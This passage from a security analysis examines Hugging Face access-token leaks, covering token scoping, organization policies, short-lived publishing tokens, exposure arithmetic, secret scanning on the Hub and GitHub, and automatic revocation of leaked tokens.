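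While stopping the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face also retrieved an unusual kind of evidence, some of the intruder's own logs, from an outside server that the models had been using as a base. It may have had much less evidence in 2024.

### From "no evidence" to "no tampering"

A report of no evidence is worth only as much as the search behind it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief changed something, and then runs a check that would detect a change with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the remaining chance of tampering is

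0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

If a check that would detect 20% of changes finds none, the chance of tampering falls only from 10% to 8.2%. If the check would detect 90% of changes, the chance falls to 1.1%. Without a check, it stays at 10%, even though the investigator could still truthfully report no evidence of tampering.

To get d close to 100%, the investigator needs a record that the intruder could not edit and that covers every affected repository for the whole period of exposure. Someone then has to compare that record with a baseline from before the exposure, using a method suited to the kind of change. For example, a malware scan of the weights would not detect a poisoned chat template.

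Adding more checks helps only if they miss different changes. If two independent checks each detect half of all changes, together they detect 75%. But if the thief has restored the old version, reading the commit history and comparing today's files would both miss commit D from the earlier example, so doing both is no better than doing one. The server's record of pushes could reveal it, as could the folder names on users' computers.

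Hugging Face met most of these conditions for its software packages in 2026. Its argument about the public repositories relies mainly on its reconstruction of the intruder's movements. The public had no comparable evidence in 2024, so the lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that no thief used a stolen Space secret to change a model.

A small publisher can be just as precise about its own findings. If the lab's 12 files all match its May 30 backup, it can tell users that today's files are intact. If it hasn't obtained the record of pushes, it should add that someone could have changed a file after June 3 and later restored it. A user who downloaded the model in August would then know to compare that copy with the lab's hashes.

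## Limiting what a leaked token can do

A publisher can limit in advance how many repositories a stolen token would open and how long it would work, but the usual settings do little to limit either. A classic token gives access to everything its owner can reach, and Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* lists the lifetime of an ordinary access token as "Until revoked".

| Measure | Hugging Face plan it needs | Main cost |
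|---|---|---|
| A separate token for each use | Any | More tokens to keep track of |
| Fine-grained tokens | Any | Working out which permissions a program needs |
| A ban on classic tokens in an organization | Team or Enterprise | Old scripts stop working there |
| An administrator's approval for each token | Team or Enterprise | Delays for members and work for admins |
| Service accounts for automated jobs | Enterprise | More identities to manage |
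| Short-lived publishing tokens | Apparently any | Securing the build system |
| Automatic revocation of tokens leaked on the Hub | Enterprise | Working programs may stop |

### One token for each purpose

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each app or use, such as a laptop, an online notebook or a server that runs models. If the notebook's token leaks, the owner can revoke it without stopping the server. The owner also knows the leak came from the notebook, because the token wasn't used anywhere else.

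Using separate tokens does not reduce what each one can access. The hypothetical user owns 5 repositories, can change 40 in one organization and can read 25 in another. If that user replaces one classic write token with three, each new token still allows changes to 45 repositories.

People tend to reuse whichever token is at hand and forget the tokens of finished projects. On paid plans, admins get a list that helps them find tokens that are unused or have not been rotated for a long time. Everyone else has to go through the tokens in their own account settings.

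### Fine-grained tokens and their presets

Hugging Face recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production, meaning in programs that a company relies on. Suppose a company's server needs a gated model, which people can download only after requesting access. Someone at the company can request access and create a token that reads only that model. Anyone who steals the token can download that model, which they might have been able to request themselves, but none of the company's private models.

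The owner of a fine-grained token has to know which permissions the program needs, and a missing one causes an error. The quickest fix is to grant every permission, which removes the benefit of using a fine-grained token.

In July 2026 Hugging Face added five token presets: Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD and Full Access. The narrow ones help careful users. Someone who only wants to send requests to hosted models can choose Inference without studying a list of permissions. But Full Access is just as easy to choose. And if the hypothetical user picks Write and attaches the first organization with one click, the new token can probably change the same 45 repositories as a classic one.

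A web link can also open the token page with a preset already selected. Hugging Face's example links select Inference and Read-Only. Someone writing a popular tutorial could instead link to Full Access to avoid questions about permission errors, and many readers would then create far more powerful tokens than they needed.

### Organization policies

Hugging Face's documentation lists three token policies that an organization on a paid plan can choose from. The default accepts every type of token. The second rejects classic tokens, and the third also requires an administrator to approve fine-grained tokens.

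If the hypothetical user's first organization bans classic tokens, a thief with the user's classic write token can change only the user's own 5 repositories. The ban works even if the organization doesn't know which tokens have leaked, so it is especially useful against old, forgotten tokens.

The ban also causes errors in every working script that uses a classic token to access the organization's repositories. Admins can reduce the disruption by first checking the list of tokens and asking members to replace the classic ones before a set date.

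A ban on classic tokens does not limit the permissions of fine-grained tokens, so it still allows one with Full Access. Requiring admin approval can stop such a token, but only if the admin reads its permissions. An admin may approve a broad token without much thought when a colleague can't work until it is approved.

The approval process also has an exception for admins: fine-grained tokens that they create for the organization are approved automatically, without notifying the other admins. These can be the most dangerous tokens to lose, and Truffle Security found 70 working tokens with admin rights in public datasets. An organization that relies on approval should therefore have few admins and review their tokens periodically.

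For automated jobs, an Enterprise organization can use a service account instead of an admin's own token. Admins can add these accounts to resource groups, which limits a job's access to one set of repositories. Service accounts don't use up a paid seat, so the organization has no financial reason to share one among several jobs.

### Short-lived tokens for automated publishing

Many publishers upload models from a build system such as GitHub Actions, which runs a job whenever the code changes. The job used to need a stored access token. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (June 2026) introduced an alternative called Trusted Publishers, similar to what the software registries PyPI and npm already offered.

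To set it up, the publisher goes to the model's settings on the Hub and enters the outside code repository that may publish to it. The publisher can also specify a branch and the file that defines the job. When the job runs, the build system issues a signed statement of which repository, branch and file it came from. The job sends this statement to the Hub with the name of the model to change. The Hub checks the signature and compares the details with the publisher's settings. If they match exactly, it returns a token that can write only to that model's repository for 60 minutes.

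This leaves no permanent token to steal. If a job prints its token in a public log, the token will have expired before a weekly search finds it. But a thief's program that watches the log continuously could still use the token within seconds.

Trusted Publishers can't replace every stored token. For downloads, Hugging Face offers a read-only version that can access gated repositories but not private ones, so a job that needs a private model still requires a stored token. A Trusted Publishers token expires an hour after the job requests it, so an overnight training job should request it at the end. A job that publishes both a model and a dataset needs a separate token for each.

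The publisher also has to secure the build system. PyPI's *Security model* warns that weaknesses in a publishing job "can be equivalent to credential compromise". If a lab enters only the name of its GitHub repository, with no branch or file, anyone who can push a branch to that repository can add a job that uploads a poisoned model, even if they have no role in the lab's organization on the Hub. Specifying the main branch and one job file prevents this, provided the lab reviews every change to that branch.

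Software that the job runs can also misuse the token. In Hugging Face's sample job, every step has permission to request the signed statement, and one step loads an outside component by a version tag. A cautious publisher would pin such components to a commit and upload from a separate job that runs as little other software as possible.

Trusted Publishers can also give an intruder lasting access. Anyone with the write role on a repository can manage its list of publishers. An intruder who gets into one of these accounts could add their own code repository to the list, then keep obtaining new tokens after the owner has revoked the stolen one. Anyone cleaning up after a break-in should check the list, and organizations with an audit log can search the log for additions.

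### What each type of leak exposes

The table below compares leaks of the hypothetical user's tokens if neither organization restricts tokens. It leaves out other people's public repositories, which anyone can read.

| Leaked token | Repositories it can read | Repositories it can change | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic write token | 70 | 45 | Until someone revokes it |
| Classic read token | 70 | 0 | Until someone revokes it |
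| Fine-grained token for one repository, with write permission | 1 | 1 | Until someone revokes it |
| Short-lived publishing token | 1 | 1 | At most 1 hour |

Suppose the user takes 30 days (720 hours) to notice a leak. Exposure, measured as the number of repositories a thief could change multiplied by the hours the thief could use the token, is 32,400 for the classic write token, 720 for the fine-grained token and 1 for the publishing token. Limiting the token to one repository reduces exposure by a factor of 45, and limiting it to one hour reduces it by a further factor of 720.

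These factors overstate the protection for a lab with one famous model. A thief needs only minutes to replace a file, and the altered file stays in place after the token expires. A short token lifetime helps this lab mainly because most leaked tokens will have expired before anyone finds them.

A classic read token can't change anything, but it lets whoever holds it copy private models. For a company whose main asset is those models, copying may do more harm than tampering, because the company can restore an altered file from a backup but can't take back a copy.

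### The plan to retire classic tokens

In May 2024, Hugging Face planned to retire classic tokens "in the near future" (quoted in SecurityWeek), once fine-grained tokens could do everything the classic ones did. About ten weeks later, its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) still called the classic types "standard" tokens.

Two and a half years after the announcement, Hugging Face has not carried out its plan to retire classic tokens. Its documentation of August 2026 describes both classic types without warning that they will be retired, and organizations accept them by default. In its July 2026 incident disclosure, the company recommended rotating access tokens but did not mention retiring the classic types. The latest changes it had announced by November 2026 include passkeys for signing in, but no end date for classic tokens.

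Hugging Face does not appear to have explained the delay or listed what fine-grained tokens still can't do, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met its own condition. A likely reason for the delay is that classic tokens don't expire and people have stored them in scripts, notebooks and servers, which would all fail on the day those tokens stopped working. The new presets may remove another obstacle, since Write and Full Access are about as convenient as a classic token.

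Hugging Face could limit the disruption by no longer issuing classic tokens but letting existing ones work for another year. Until then, organizations on paid plans can ban classic tokens, and other users can delete theirs.

### Secret scanning on the Hub

Lanyado's 2023 complaint that Hugging Face did too little about exposed tokens may have been slightly unfair. An undated copy of older Hugging Face documentation describes a bot that searched the code of Spaces for credentials and opened a discussion when it found one. But the bot covered only Spaces, and a discussion on a public Space shows both the owner and strangers where to find the credential.

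By August 2024 Hugging Face had added TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner, to the checks it runs on every push. The scanner examines each new or changed file and tests any credentials it finds (Leon, *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets*). If a credential works, Hugging Face emails the user. The scanner does not block the upload, so a token in a public repository is already exposed when the email arrives.

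The system can miss a leaked token or fail to notify the user. Hugging Face sends no email if its test of a credential fails, and a network error can make the test fail even when the credential works. Users can also turn the emails off. A scan of new and changed files won't find a token in an older file unless Hugging Face has searched the existing files separately. Scanning repository files also doesn't cover the logs and container images in which Gu and colleagues found credentials.

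A publisher can avoid some of these gaps by running TruffleHog on a folder before uploading it. This is safer than scanning the account afterward because it can catch a token before anyone else sees it. TruffleHog's feature for scanning Hub accounts also skipped files in Git Large File Storage, which large datasets often use, when Leon announced it.

For Enterprise organizations, Ayrey reports that Hugging Face immediately revokes any Hugging Face token pushed to a public repository or storage bucket. The working tokens he found were not covered, either because the owner had leaked them from an account without the Enterprise plan or because someone had scraped them into another dataset. He adds that many owners of leaked credentials never act on the warnings they get.

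For people who upload their own tokens, Hugging Face now does much of what Lasso asked for in 2023, but the owner of a token that someone else scraped into a dataset may still get no warning.

### Secret scanning on GitHub

GitHub began scanning for Hugging Face user tokens about a year after Lasso's report. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (January 2025) lists them among the types added "over the last few months".

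GitHub's push protection can also block a leak before it happens by rejecting a push that contains a credential it recognizes. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub's new push protection changes* reports that GitHub turned this on by default for all public repositories, and GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* shows that it covered Hugging Face user tokens by October 2025. Blocking the push is better than sending an email after the upload because the token never becomes public.

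That month GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025) also announced push protection for Hugging Face's organization tokens. Hugging Face had removed those tokens more than a year earlier, so the change came too late to protect anyone.

A contributor can bypass the block, for example because they assume the warning is a false alarm. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that push protection recognizes only the newest versions of a token's format, because older formats cause more false alarms. A 2026 copy of GitHub's table lists more than one version of Hugging Face user tokens, so an old token may get through. Scanning is free for public repositories, but organizations must pay to use it on private ones.

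By 2026 GitHub could also recognize a Hugging Face token encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as text. It could test whether a token worked, but only for paying customers. It is unclear whether GitHub sends the tokens it finds to Hugging Face so that Hugging Face can revoke them.

GitHub's blocking of Hugging Face tokens has not yet obviously reduced leaks. GitGuardian counted about as many leaked tokens on public GitHub in 2025 as in 2024. But GitHub may have blocked them for only part of 2025, so the 2026 figure will be a better test.

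### Whether to revoke leaked tokens automatically

Companies that issue credentials differ on whether to revoke leaked ones automatically. When GitHub finds a token for crates.io, the main library of Rust software, crates.io disables it and notifies the owner. This takes a few seconds, according to GitHub (2023). GitHub (2024) reports that Anthropic also revokes the keys GitHub forwards, while the cloud service Volcengine only emails the user and leaves the key working.

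The argument for waiting to revoke a leaked token is that something important may depend on it. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) lets people report exposed GitHub tokens for revocation, but advises them to contact the owner first if possible and to consider replacing the token beforehand. This is reasonable for a token in a private repository that only colleagues can read, but a stranger may find a token in a public file at any time, including when its owner can't respond.

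Revoking a leaked token immediately is worthwhile if the expected harm from waiting for its owner to act exceeds the cost of interrupting the program that uses it. Suppose the interruption costs $2,000. If a thief could do $500,000 of damage by altering a popular model, immediate revocation is worthwhile when the chance of misuse before the owner acts is above 0.4% (2,000/500,000). If the token can only read one gated model, and theft of that model would cost $1,000, the interruption costs more than the theft.

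Immediately revoking every token found in a public file is simpler and safer than revoking only the powerful ones and giving the owners of the others a day to respond. Hugging Face knows each token's permissions, but they don't reliably show how much harm a leak could do, since a read token may open a private repository that contains a database password. Immediate revocation also reaches owners who overlook warning emails, because they will eventually notice that a program has stopped.

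Hugging Face should therefore extend automatic revocation to all accounts and to tokens that others have scraped into datasets. Someone could abuse this by uploading a stranger's token to get it revoked, but anyone who has the full token can already revoke it through the public endpoint.

Publishers can prepare for a sudden revocation by giving each program its own token, so that revoking one token stops only one program. A server that has already loaded a private model can keep running after its token is revoked, then fail weeks later when it restarts and tries to download the model again. After replacing a revoked token, the owner should therefore restart every program that used it to make sure none still depends on the old one.
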